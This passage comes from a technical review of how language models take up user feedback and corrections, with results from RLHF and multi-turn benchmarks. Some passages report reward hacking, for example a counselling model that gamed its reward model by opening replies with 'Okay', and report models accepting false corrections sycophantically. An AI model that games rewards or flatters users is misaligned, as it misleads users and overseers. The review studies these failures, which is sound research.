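After training, the model takes up the correction about 65% of the time. This calculation doesn't depend on whether the correction is true. If a user wrongly insists that a treaty dates from 1921 and the labellers can't tell that the date is wrong, they will prefer the reply that accepts it just as often, and the model will also accept it about 65% of the time.

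If labellers notice the error, and the reward model learns to recognize such cases, the difference becomes −1 and acceptance falls to 3%. Labellers may also spot false corrections that the reward model can't. Suppose that 80% of corrections are true and that labellers always know which ones. They then choose the reply that takes up the correction 73% of the time when it is true and 27% when it is false, or 64% overall. A reward model that can't separate the two cases learns a difference of 0.57 for both.

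| Case | Reward difference | Taken up after training |
|---|---|---|
| True correction | 1 | 65% |
| False correction that labellers don't notice | 1 | 65% |
| False correction that labellers and reward model recognize | −1 | 3% |
| Any correction, if only labellers can tell true from false | 0.57 | 44% |

In the last case, careful labelling makes the model take up fewer corrections, but it still takes up true and false ones at the same rate, 44%. To learn to favour true corrections, the model needs a reward that depends on whether the user is right. Measurements of capitulation are needed to show how often real models fail this way.

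The formula describes the optimum, which real training may not reach. For the smaller Llama 2 models, Meta set $\beta$ to 0.01 and rescaled the rewards. A difference of 1 in the rescaled reward would multiply the odds by $e^{100}$, so the optimal policy would take up practically every correction. But training ran for only 200 to 400 iterations, so its length probably mattered more than the optimum.

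### Credit for the next reply only

So far, the correction has already been in the conversation. A model can also influence what feedback it gets, by asking a question or by showing a rough outline before writing the full text. Standard RLHF gives no credit for the benefits of this, because it treats the conversation so far as a fixed context and rewards only the next reply. Here is that objective above one that rewards the whole conversation:

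$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Next reply:}\quad & \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\,x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right] \\[8pt]
\text{Conversation:}\quad & \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\,x_1 \sim \mathcal{D},\; y_h \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x_h),\; x_{h+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid x_h, y_h)}\left[\, R(x_{H+1}) - \beta \sum_{h=1}^{H} \log \frac{\pi(y_h \mid x_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid x_h)} \right]
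\end{aligned}$$

In both formulas, $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of starting contexts. In the second, the model writes $H$ replies, $x_h$ is the conversation before reply $y_h$, and $p$ describes how the user responds. $R$ scores the finished conversation, $x_{H+1}$. If the model writes only one reply and the user doesn't respond, the second formula reduces to the first.

The two objectives differ in $p$. The first does not include the user's reaction to $y$. The second can reward a question that prompts the user to supply a missing detail, if this leads to a better final answer.

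Labellers could in theory make up for this by rewarding good questions, but *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) explains why this is difficult. When a request lacks necessary information, asking for it may be better than answering, but a rater can't tell without seeing what the user says and how the model uses it. An outline is at the same disadvantage when compared with a finished text. *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025) suggests that not seeing the rest of the conversation is one reason human annotators did not fully agree with rankings based on the outcomes of simulated conversations.

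One solution, used in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024), is to have annotators answer each of the model's questions and see the resulting final answer before they give their preference. If a question leads to no improvement, they prefer the response that answers directly.

Without such measures, preference optimization can discourage questions. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) reports that the longer a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model was trained with DPO, the less its use of clarifying questions, follow-ups and acknowledgements matched human use.

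RLHF on multi-turn dialogues can reward a model for taking up a correction made earlier in the dialogue, but comparing individual replies gives it no credit for inviting one. *Step-Audio-R1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a speech model whose RLHF stage uses multi-turn dialogues but compares the model's reply with a reference reply to the same dialogue history. The successor to that stage, in *StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report* (2026), mixes multi-turn dialogues with single prompts, partly so that the model stays faithful to what the user said earlier.

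### Rewarding the whole conversation

Shani and colleagues tested the conversation-level objective in a simulated lesson. A teacher model had to explain a topic to a student model without knowing in advance the student's preferred way of learning, such as class discussion. In one sample conversation, the student asks for a discussion and the teacher insists on lecturing, while in another the teacher agrees to try one. T5 models, an older type of language model, played both roles, with 770 million or 3 billion parameters. Google's Gemini Ultra supplied the preferences in place of human labellers.

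For single-turn RLHF, Gemini compared two possible replies at the same point and judged their effect on the overall conversation, while for multi-turn RLHF it compared complete conversations. Gemini also judged the results, on 1,000 conversations for each pairing. It chose the multi-turn version's conversations 55% of the time at the smaller size and 82% at the larger size.

Another method, multi-turn preference optimization (MTPO), compares whole conversations instead of using a fixed reward. The policy produces two conversations, a preference model estimates which is better, and training moves the policy towards that one. An idealized version provably converges to a Nash equilibrium, here a policy that no alternative beats on average once the KL penalty is included. In practice, a variant of MTPO beat single-turn RLHF 72% of the time at the smaller size and more than 90% at the larger.

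The researchers also tried labelling single replies by continuing the conversation to its end after each one. Multi-turn RLHF still won 59% of the time against this baseline, with a smaller model as judge. They suspect such labels go out of date because a reply's consequences depend on the policy's later behaviour, which changes during training.

These results support rewarding whole conversations, but no person took part as student or judge. They also don't separate responding to feedback from other ways a teacher could win, such as explaining more clearly or choosing a better opening.

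Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, kept a score for each reply but based it on what happens afterwards. Their multiturn-aware reward is the average score of the conversations that could follow a reply:

$$\text{MR}(x_h, y_h) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{future} \,\sim\, p,\,\pi}\big[ R(x_h,\, y_h,\, \text{future}) \big]$$

The researchers estimated the reward by having GPT-4o mini play a user with a hidden goal and continue the conversation. The reward combined success at the task with a language model's rating of the interaction, minus a penalty for length. Looking only two turns ahead gave a good balance between benefit and computation. The researchers used these rewards to train Llama 3.1 8B with PPO and DPO on document writing, programming and mathematics.

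In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The original model immediately writes one that converts everything to lower case and removes common words, without asking whether the user wants this. The simulated user objects, but the final program is still wrong. The model trained with the multiturn-aware reward first asks what the user wants and then writes a correct program. A judge that rated only the helpfulness of the first reply preferred the immediate answer, while the multiturn-aware reward was much higher for the question.

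The table compares the original model, the same model prompted to ask questions, and the version trained with DPO on newly generated conversations.

| Task and measure | Original | Prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, overlap with a target text (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs that pass the tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Correct mathematical answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

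Wu and colleagues report an average relative gain of 18.5% over the prompted model, but the absolute gains are 2 to 4 points. Ratings for interactivity rose much more, from 62 to 92 out of 100 for documents, but the training reward included a similar rating. A comparison on the document task is more convincing. Scoring the immediate reply for task success, efficiency and interactivity worked less well without simulating future turns, so the gains don't come only from a better list of criteria.

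In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time spent by 10.4%. One participant complained that the original model agreed with almost everything. A participant who used the trained model complained that it asked for information they had already provided, which suggests that a model can learn to ask for feedback without learning to use it.

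The model trained on programming also asked for clarification more often when answering questions about a text, whether or not the questions were ambiguous. It asked in 53% of the ambiguous cases, up from 16% for the original model, and in 28% of the unambiguous cases, where asking was unnecessary, up from 10%.

Researchers have since tried to replace simulated users with evidence from real ones. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a model that predicts how real users will behave at several later points in a conversation. Training on any single predicted behaviour made the assistant worse in other respects, but combining several helped it reach long-term goals that were hard to train for directly.

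Training over several turns also does not prevent reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without improving its answers. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a counselling model on a reward model of psychologists' preferences. When the model was trained on only the next reply, the share of replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and results on an independent benchmark eventually declined even as the reward kept rising. Reward hacking still occurred when the model was trained on conversations of several turns with a simulated patient.

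False corrections remain a problem under the conversation-level objective too, and how serious the problem is depends largely on how $R$ measures success. Wu and colleagues checked mathematical answers against known solutions, so a model that accepted a user's false correction would normally lose reward. If $R$ measured only the user's satisfaction, accepting the false correction could earn the model more reward, since a user who never discovers the mistake may leave satisfied.

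## Measuring whether a model uses the feedback it is given

In most tests of whether a model uses feedback, a student model attempts a problem whose answer a program can check. If the attempt fails, a teacher, which may be another model or a copy of the student, comments on it without revealing the answer, and the student tries again. This repeats until the student succeeds or runs out of attempts. The teacher must withhold the answer because a student that copied it would look as if it had understood the comment.

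### Gains and retries

Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, describe results from this protocol with three main measures. Accuracy after $K$ attempts, or acc@$K$, is the share of problems the student has solved by its $K$th attempt. Raw gain is the rise since the first attempt. Normalized gain divides that rise by the share of problems the student failed at first:

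$$\text{gain@}K = \text{acc@}K - \text{acc@}1, \qquad \text{ngain@}K = \frac{\text{acc@}K - \text{acc@}1}{1 - \text{acc@}1}$$

Suppose a student solves 40% of the problems on its first attempt and 70% within ten attempts. The raw gain is 30 percentage points. The normalized gain is 30/60, or 0.5, because the student eventually solved half of the 60% it had first failed. A student that goes from 90% to 95% gains 5 points but has the same normalized gain.

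Neither measure shows how much the comments contributed. Measuring that requires a retry baseline, in which the student gets the same number of attempts but no comments. If the student from the example reaches 60% this way, retries account for 20 points of the 30-point gain and the comments for the other 10.

In the baseline, Cupiał and colleagues asked students for "a corrected solution". Like "Please answer again", this wording implies that the last answer was wrong, so the comparison isolates the effect of the comments' content from the effect of learning that the attempt failed.

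Because the exchange stops at the first correct answer, acc@$K$ cannot fall as $K$ increases. The metric does not penalize a student that changes its answer after every message, whatever the message says, because nobody objects to a correct answer. High gains show that a model can recover from mistakes. Measuring whether it responds selectively to feedback also requires false objections to correct answers.

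### What comments add to retries

Cupiał and colleagues tested 13 open models with 1 billion to 120 billion parameters. The models came from Llama 3.1 and 3.2 (2024), GPT-OSS (2025), and Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 (both 2026). Every model served as both student and teacher, making 169 pairs. The tasks were olympiad mathematics, contest programming, language puzzles from Linguini, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles in which the student must infer a rule from a few examples.

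The teachers did not see the solutions, but for programming and the grid puzzles they received a report from the checking program. The student saw the problem, its latest attempt and the comment on that attempt. The table gives average accuracy after ten attempts, with the raw gain in points in brackets. The last column uses the teacher that worked best for each student.

| Task | Retries only | Comments from the same model | Comments from the best teacher |
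|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics | 43.9% (+20.7) | 48.6% (+24.7) | 60.5% (+36.9) |
| Contest programming | 52.8% (+17.8) | 57.0% (+23.8) | 68.7% (+35.1) |
| Linguini | 12.0% (+7.6) | 12.6% (+9.1) | 21.6% (+17.6) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 18.2% (+11.6) | 26.9% (+17.1) | 33.2% (+23.1) |

Retries alone produced roughly half the gain that students made with their best teachers. A model's comments on its own work added at most 6 points of gain, while the best teachers added between 10 and 17. Some models did worse with their own comments. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, solved 67.8% of the mathematics problems with retries and 61.5% with its own comments.

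Picking the best of 13 teachers after seeing the results somewhat exaggerates the teachers' effect, because part of the winner's lead may be luck. But Gemma 4 26B was the best mathematics teacher for ten of the 13 students, which is unlikely to happen by luck. For ARC-AGI-1, the gains are more reliable than the final accuracies, because Gemma 4 31B's starting accuracy differed between runs. Before receiving any comments, it solved about 10% of the puzzles on its first attempt in the retry runs and 53% in the self-feedback runs.

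Most of the improvement came early. The second attempt, the first made after a comment, accounted for 31% to 58% of the total gain, depending on the task.

Gains depended far more on the student than on the teacher. Student identity alone explained 80% to 96% of the variation in gains across student-teacher pairs, and teacher identity alone explained 1% to 13%. The teacher still made a difference. For a given student, final accuracy was on average 9 to 16 points higher with the best teacher than with the worst. In 30% to 41% of comparisons, depending on the task, the teacher that solved fewer problems on its own first attempt got better results from the same student.

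Cupiał and colleagues conclude that first-attempt accuracy and the use of feedback are different abilities. Their main example compares GPT-OSS-120B with Gemma 4 31B. Adding the retry runs to this comparison, here for programming, makes it less clear-cut:

| Share of programming problems solved | GPT-OSS-120B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 68.3% | 57.5% |
| Ten attempts, averaged over teachers | 81.2% | 91.1% |
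| Ten attempts, retries only | 77.5% | 84.2% |
| Ten attempts, best teacher | 86.5% | 93.0% |

GPT-OSS started well ahead of Gemma but finished well behind it. Its normalized gain with an average teacher was 0.41, compared with 0.79 for Gemma, so a test that allows only one attempt misses something important. But Gemma also overtook GPT-OSS when the models retried without any comments, and the best teacher added about 9 points to the retry result for both. Much of Gemma's advantage in programming therefore came from benefiting more from another attempt. Gemma also made somewhat better use of comments, if the 9 points are measured as a share of the problems that retries left unsolved. With its best teacher, Gemma solved 56% of those problems and GPT-OSS solved 40%.

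A student can also do poorly because the teacher's comments are poor. In further runs with only Gemma 4 models, the researchers gave the teacher the correct answer and told it not to reveal it. On Linguini, accuracy after ten attempts rose from 19.5% to 46.3%. This means many students could use good comments but hadn't been getting them. In mathematics the same change made little difference. Some teachers revealed the answer, but when another model audited the mathematics and Linguini comments to one student, it found leaks in no more than 5% of them.

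These students could make up to ten attempts, whereas *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares single rewrites of a flawed answer, made with and without feedback on what was wrong. The test set has 2,000 synthetic examples, covering four ways of corrupting an answer, and 1,000 natural ones. The figures show how often the rewrite fixed the flaw.

| Examples | Model | Without feedback | With feedback |
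|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Large | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Synthetic | Small | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Natural | Large | 70% | 89% |
| Natural | Small | 26% | 53% |

The same model rewrites the same answer each time, so only the feedback varies. The large model fixed most of the synthetic flaws without feedback, so feedback added only 9 points on those examples, compared with 19 on the natural ones. A likely reason is that synthetic flaws are easier to spot, whereas a real complaint may depend on something only the user knows. Anyone who tests a strong model only on synthetic flaws could wrongly conclude that it hardly needs feedback.

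### Feedback written from the full solution

If comments are sometimes poor, the obvious next step is to make them as good as possible. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, gave the teacher the correct answer and, where one existed, a worked solution. Their students were Llama 3.3 (2024), Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick (both April 2025), and Claude 3.7 (February 2025) with and without extended thinking. The models worked on nine tasks and saw all their earlier attempts and the comments on them. They received one of three grades of feedback:

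- Binary feedback told the model that its answer was incorrect and asked it to try again.
- For self-generated feedback, a copy of the student read the solution and wrote a comment explaining the mistake.
- For strong-model feedback, GPT-4.1 mini, from April 2025, wrote the comment from the same material.

Software then masked any mention of the correct answer in the comments.

Llama 4 Maverick scored higher with feedback from a strong model than with binary feedback. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American school mathematics competition, it solved 22 problems (73.3%) after ten rounds with strong-model feedback, compared with 14 (46.7%) with binary feedback. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it reached 96.5%, compared with 85.9%. Binary feedback serves as a kind of retry baseline, so the differences reflect the content of the comments.

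The shortfall is easy to see on AIME, where eight problems remained unsolved even after the model had received several comments based on the full solution. GPQA scores are higher, but each question has only four options, so a model that never repeated a rejected option would find the right one within four attempts, without understanding any of the science. Maverick had ten attempts, with its rejected answers in view, and still failed 14% of the questions under binary feedback, so it must have repeated options it had already been told were wrong.

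Jiang, Zhang and colleagues compared each model's results with a target accuracy, the score it would reach if it made full use of the feedback. To estimate this target, they had to work out why problems remained unsolved, since some comments are wrong or vague and some problems are ambiguous. They used OpenAI's o4-mini to sort the Claude models' remaining failures into feedback resistance, poor feedback and other causes. It agreed with human annotators in 96% of the cases the annotators checked.

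Suppose a model has solved 80% of a set of problems after ten rounds, and resistance to feedback caused 65% of the remaining failures. Full use of the feedback would add 0.65 × 20, or 13 percentage points, so the model's target is 93%. Resistance accounted for 65% of Claude 3.7's remaining failures on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and 72% on TriviaQA. It accounted for all the remaining failures on AIME and GPQA, so Claude 3.7 would have scored 100% on both if it had fully used the feedback. Every model levelled off below its target on every task.

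"Resistance" may be a misleading name for some of these failures. One problem asked for the probability that a random point in a rectangle lies closer to the centre than to any corner. Llama 4 Scout answered 1/4 instead of 1/2, after assuming that the region was a rectangle with sides half as long. The comment correctly explained that slanted lines bound the region. When asked whether its view of the problem had changed, the model said yes and restated the comment accurately. But its next attempt again described a region with sides half as long and gave 1/4. This failure counts as resistance whether the model stuck to its old answer or lacked the geometry to find a new one.

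The researchers tested several explanations:

- Familiarity with the subject didn't explain which answers resisted correction. They measured it by Wikipedia page views for the people and things in a question.
- Harder problems didn't consistently lead to more resistance. Llama 4 Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit multiplication.
- The models mostly got stuck on different questions. Of the GPQA questions that at least one of the three Llama models missed, all three missed only 7%.
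- Confidence did matter, depending on how they measured it. The average probability of the tokens in the first answer was a poor predictor of improvement. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies when a model answers the same question many times, did predict it. If the model kept giving the same answer, feedback was less likely to change it.

The last finding makes sense if an answer the model almost always gives is also the most likely continuation after a correction. But the finding is a correlation and doesn't identify the mechanism.

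The researchers tried two remedies that made the model's answers more varied. They first raised the temperature slightly each round, which makes word choice more random, but this hardly helped. They then also had the model write 25 answers per round, discarded any it had given in earlier rounds, and picked one of the rest at random. This worked better but still didn't reach the target. On multiple-choice questions, discarding rejected options raises the odds of success even if the model ignores every comment, so part of the improvement has little to do with using feedback.

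### Exact reports of every error

Even comments written from a full solution can be unclear or miss the most important mistake. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided these problems in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* by choosing tasks where a program can list every remaining error. A model writes a short text that must meet several constraints, and the program reports exactly which ones the text violates. The model then has up to eight revisions to produce a version that meets them all.

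There were 480 cases in each of three groups. Exact-length tasks require a specific number of words and certain phrases, and the report gives the current count, the target, the number of words to add or remove and any missing phrases. Lexical tasks require specific words, sometimes in specific positions. Compositional tasks combine a number of sentences with forbidden words or limits on sentence length. The study, from September 2026, tested 19 models released between 2024 and 2026. Here are eight of them:

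| Model | Released | Exact length | Lexical | Compositional | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 2026 | 96.2% | 82.3% | 99.8% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 2026 | 70.1% | 54.8% | 97.1% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2026 | 43.0% | 65.4% | 98.5% | 69.0% |
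| Qwen3 32B | 2025 | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 2025 | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% | 17.4% |

These figures include first drafts that already met every constraint, so they don't measure how often a model fixed its mistakes. For the two leading models, this hardly affects the conclusion. Even if 90% of GPT-5.6 Sol's first drafts had been right, a final success rate of 99.8% would mean that it fixed 98% of the rest. It is no longer reasonable to claim that language models in general can't reliably act on corrections.

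Newer and larger models weren't always better, however. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, did better overall than Qwen3.7 Plus. To check that this wasn't just due to better first drafts, the researchers had different models revise the same drafts. Starting from drafts by GLM-4 9B, Llama 3.1 8B reached the required length with all the required phrases in 85.4% of cases, while GLM-4 itself did so in 8.3%. Llama did even better with other models' drafts than with its own.

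In another experiment, the researchers kept each draft fixed and varied only the target length in the report. They then compared the number of words the model was supposed to add or remove with the number it actually did, which measures responsiveness directly. Qwen3 30B-A3B's median change was zero for every tested request, from removing 10 words to adding 20. Qwen3 32B tended to remove too many words when the text was too long and add too few when it was too short. Instruction tuning changed these patterns differently for Llama and Qwen. A success rate alone would not distinguish a model that ignores a request from one that overshoots.

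In 84.8% of the failures on exact-length tasks, the model exactly repeated an earlier draft at least once. More than half of these failures ended with three identical drafts in a row, even though the program had just reported what was wrong with them. This fits Kwon and colleagues' finding that old attempts in the context encourage repetition.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues tested whether the conversation history causes models to repeat themselves. They took 203 exact-length runs in which Llama 3.1 8B or GLM-4 9B had started to repeat itself, and continued each one both with the full history and with only the task, the current draft and the current report. Removing the history raised the chance that the next revision was new by 42 percentage points for Llama and 49 for GLM-4, but it raised final success by only 11 and 5 points. On the other tasks, removing the history sometimes made repetition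 worse. Old drafts evidently contribute to these failures, but most of the models' difficulty has other causes.

Near-perfect scores on these tasks don't show whether the same models use feedback well on hard reasoning problems. When the feedback is that a text is seven words too short, the fix is clear and many different texts would meet the requirement. The comment on the rectangle problem was just as accurate, but the model still had to work out a new region and calculate its area, and only one answer was right. In the terms of the Battleship analysis, the length feedback explains how to correct the mistake, while the geometry comment mostly identifies where it is. A model that misses a word count also has no settled belief that the count was right, so there is less for the correction to overcome. In *Feedback Friction*, the answers that models failed to correct were confident answers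 to factual and mathematical questions.

The AIME and GPQA results come from models released by April 2025, more than a year before Claude Opus 5. They show that good comments sometimes failed with those models, but they are weak evidence about how often such comments fail now. A fair test of a newer model would need problems that it still gets wrong at first, because a model that solves every problem on its first attempt receives no feedback.

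### Instructions and preferences that arrive gradually

In ordinary conversations, a later message often adds something the user left out of the first one. This can make the model's earlier answer wrong, even if the message doesn't mention that answer. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how well models handle this. They split complete instructions into pieces and had GPT-4o mini play a user who revealed at most one piece per message.

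In one of their examples, Jay wants 60 snowballs and can make 20 an hour. If none melted, he would need three hours. But two melt every 15 minutes, so he gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours. A model given the whole problem at once can account for the melting from the start. If that detail comes last, a model that has already answered "three hours" must recognize that its answer no longer holds, without being told that it is wrong.

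The researchers tested 15 models, including Llama 3.1 8B from 2024 and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025, on six tasks such as writing code and database queries. The models averaged 90% when they received the complete instruction and 65% when it arrived in pieces. Every model's performance dropped, even in conversations with only two turns, and even though the rules were generous. The simulated user eventually supplied all the necessary information, and the conversation ended as soon as the model gave a correct answer.

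Performance fell mainly because the models became less reliable. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues simulated more than 200,000 conversations, repeating the same tasks, and compared each model's best runs with its worst. The best runs were only slightly worse than when the models had complete instructions, but the gap between best and worst grew considerably. So the models could often combine the pieces of the instructions correctly but didn't do so consistently.

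The researchers link the drop to models writing overly long replies, offering a complete solution too early, making wrong assumptions about missing details, and relying too much on their own earlier attempts. This reliance resembles the repetition in the other experiments, but here the model isn't told that its earlier attempt was wrong. The drop may therefore reflect a failure to detect that the new information conflicts with the answer, a bad revision after detecting it, or both. An explicit correction removes the need to detect the conflict.

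Some feedback expresses a preference, for which there is no correct answer. A user who repeatedly chooses short, informal replies over detailed ones is giving this kind of feedback, and a model with access to those choices could adapt to them. It is hard to measure whether the model does so if one reply is better regardless of the user's preferences, because the model could then pick that reply without using the user's history.

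*In-Context Personalized Alignment with Feedback History under Counterfactual Evaluation* (2025) avoids this by using synthetic users with different preferences, so any candidate reply can be the right one for some user. Only the feedback in the context shows which reply a particular user would prefer. If the model's choice doesn't change when the researchers swap one user's history for another's, it isn't using the feedback. Off-the-shelf models struggled both to predict which reply a user would prefer and to write one that suited them. Fine-tuned models with only 7 to 8 billion parameters did better, and the researchers concluded that such training was "almost necessary" for models to use the history.

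## How post-training changes the use of correct feedback

Training a model specifically to use feedback can help, as the experiments with preference histories showed. Most post-training has other aims, and could strengthen or weaken the use of correct feedback. Researchers have tested this by comparing versions of the same model before and after post-training. The results vary by model and task, and most of these comparisons change more than one thing at once.

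### Base models and their chat versions

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison with MINT, a benchmark of 586 problems covering reasoning, programming and ALFWorld, a text-based game about household chores. A model has five turns per problem. On each turn it can run Python code or propose a solution, but it may propose at most two solutions. In one condition, the only comment it receives is "Your answer is wrong" after a failed first proposal. In the other, GPT-4 also comments on each turn, without access to the correct solution. Both conditions allow the same number of turns, so the difference in results shows how much GPT-4's comments help beyond the chance to retry.

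The table gives success rates before and after post-training, and the gain from the comments in percentage points. Vicuna is a version of Llama 2 that other developers fine-tuned.

| Base model | Training | Without comments | With comments | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B | SFT | 4.3% → 8.7% | 16.2% → 25.9% | 11.9 → 17.2 |
| Code Llama 13B | SFT | 18.4% → 14.5% | 31.9% → 22.4% | 13.5 → 7.8 |
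| Code Llama 34B | SFT | 28.2% → 17.1% | 42.7% → 27.3% | 14.5 → 10.2 |
| Lemur 70B | SFT | 26.3% → 37.0% | 33.8% → 43.7% | 7.5 → 6.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | SFT (Vicuna) | 9.7% → 12.6% | 14.7% → 21.7% | 4.9 → 9.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | SFT (Vicuna) | 14.5% → 8.4% | 23.2% → 10.4% | 8.7 → 2.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | RLHF | 9.7% → 7.3% | 14.7% → 9.0% | 4.9 → 1.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | RLHF | 14.5% → 11.9% | 23.2% → 17.6% | 8.7 → 5.6 |
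| Llama 2 70B | RLHF | 26.4% → 17.9% | 35.3% → 26.6% | 8.9 → 8.7 |

Wang and colleagues concluded that SFT and RLHF generally hurt performance over several turns. After SFT, Code Llama 34B's success rate was 11.1 points lower without comments and 15.4 points lower with them. After RLHF, Llama 2 70B's rate was 8.5 points lower without comments and 8.7 points lower with them. These last two drops are nearly equal, so the model did worse on multi-turn tasks but lost almost none of its gain from the comments. The smaller Llama 2 models each lost about 3 points of that gain.

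Almost all of the 70B model's decline came from the household game, where its success rate without comments fell from 59.0% to 21.6%. On reasoning problems, its success rate rose slightly, from 18.7% to 20.2%. Something in the training made the model worse at the game, but it could still use advice. GPT-4's comments added 20.1 points to the RLHF version's success rate in the game, compared with 14.2 for the base model.

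The researchers name Vicuna 7B and Lemur 70B as exceptions to the decline, and suspect that both benefited from SFT on ShareGPT, a collection of multi-turn conversations between people and ChatGPT. Code Llama 7B also improved. Lemur's success rate rose by about 10 points both with and without comments, while its gain from comments fell slightly, which is another reason to report the gain separately.

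Some of the declines come from formatting errors. On every programming problem, the fine-tuned Code Llama 34B marked its code with a tag from its training data instead of the one the instructions required, and its success rate without comments on these problems fell from 18.4% to 2.2%. Vicuna 13B added stray backslashes to its code on 90% of programming problems, probably because about 15% of the ShareGPT conversations contain the same error. Formatting doesn't explain all of the declines, though, because Code Llama 34B never used the wrong tag on reasoning problems and its gain from comments on them still fell from 13.0 to 5.4 points.

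Wang and colleagues cautioned that it is hard to conclude from the Llama 2 results that RLHF hurts performance in general. Llama 2's chat models also went through SFT before RLHF, so comparing them with the base models shows the combined effect of both stages. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, and the benchmark is now mainly of historical interest.

### Checking that both sides understand each other

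A model that asks the right question may get useful feedback before it makes a mistake. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* examines three "grounding acts", which people use to make sure they understand each other. A clarifying question checks what the other person meant, an acknowledgement such as "I see" signals understanding, and a follow-up question asks for more detail.

The researchers took 100 conversations each from emotional support, English lessons and attempts to persuade someone to donate to charity. Each time the supporter, teacher or persuader was about to reply, a model read the conversation so far and wrote its own version of the message. GPT-4 then classified the human and generated messages. On average, the generated messages were 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain a grounding act. In the support conversations, people asked a follow-up question in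 28% of their messages and GPT-3.5 in 11%. People asked for clarification in 3% of their messages, and GPT-3.5 never did.

The researchers compared four versions of Llama 7B on the support conversations to see which training stage mattered. Two started from the same SFT model and were then trained on human preferences, one with DPO and one with PPO.

| Share of messages with | People | Base | SFT | SFT + DPO | SFT + PPO |
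|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A follow-up question | 27.9% | 15.6% | 15.2% | 11.2% | 12.1% |
| An acknowledgement | 12.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% | 16.1% | 14.1% |
| A clarifying question | 3.1% | 3.0% | 2.2% | 2.1% | 2.6% |

Grounding acts were 12% less common after DPO than in the SFT model and 7% less common after PPO, averaged over the three types. Most of the drop came from follow-up questions. Clarifying questions became slightly more common after PPO, but they were so rare in every version that the differences mean little.

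The larger effect was on timing. Cohen's kappa, which measured how much models and people agreed beyond chance on when to use grounding acts, fell by about 40% after either kind of preference training. In the separate experiment with Mistral 7B, acknowledgements rose from 12% to 19% of messages even though agreement fell as DPO went on.

Mistral's preference data probably explains part of this. Of the preferred replies, 13.8% contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. One would expect this bias when judges compare single replies without seeing what a question leads to. Prompting GPT-3.5 to use grounding acts carefully raised its follow-up questions to 42% of messages, well above the human rate, but improved their timing only modestly.

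This is the clearest evidence here that preference optimization can make a model worse at a conversational skill, in this case inviting feedback. But a model that asks few questions may still use every correction it receives.

### Repeated answers after reinforcement learning

Many recent models also go through RLVR, which rewards correct answers and, unlike RLHF, doesn't use human preferences. It usually rewards a single answer to each problem, so the model doesn't practice revising its answers.

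In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how such training affects later attempts. They compared models before and after training, letting each retry when its answer was wrong, and measured the share of answers that the model had not already given to the same problem.

| Model size | Algorithm | New answers before | New answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
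| 32 billion | DAPO | 78.0% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | PPO | 57.6% | 51.7% |
| 1.5 billion | Dr. GRPO | 38.0% | 15.4% |
| 0.5 billion | GRPO | 34.0% | 24.3% |

The researchers also trained their own model. On about 70% of the problems it failed in all five turns, it gave the same wrong answer every time.

Their explanation is that single-turn reinforcement learning concentrates probability on fewer answers. If $q(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$, the chance that two independent attempts agree is the sum of the squared probabilities. This sum has a lower limit:

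$$\sum_y q(y)^2 \;\geq\; e^{-H(q)}$$

Here $H(q)$ is the entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer half the time and each of five others 10% of the time. Two independent attempts agree 30% of the time, and five attempts all agree about 3% of the time. If training raises the most common wrong answer to 90% and leaves 2% for each of the others, two attempts agree 81% of the time and five all agree 59% of the time.

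This calculation assumes that the model ignores the feedback both before and after training. Repetition can therefore increase without any loss of responsiveness as defined earlier. "Try again" is also practically the neutral message $f_0$ from that definition, so the experiment can't show whether training weakens the use of an informative correction. Still, a model that made full use of even this message would not repeat the rejected answer.

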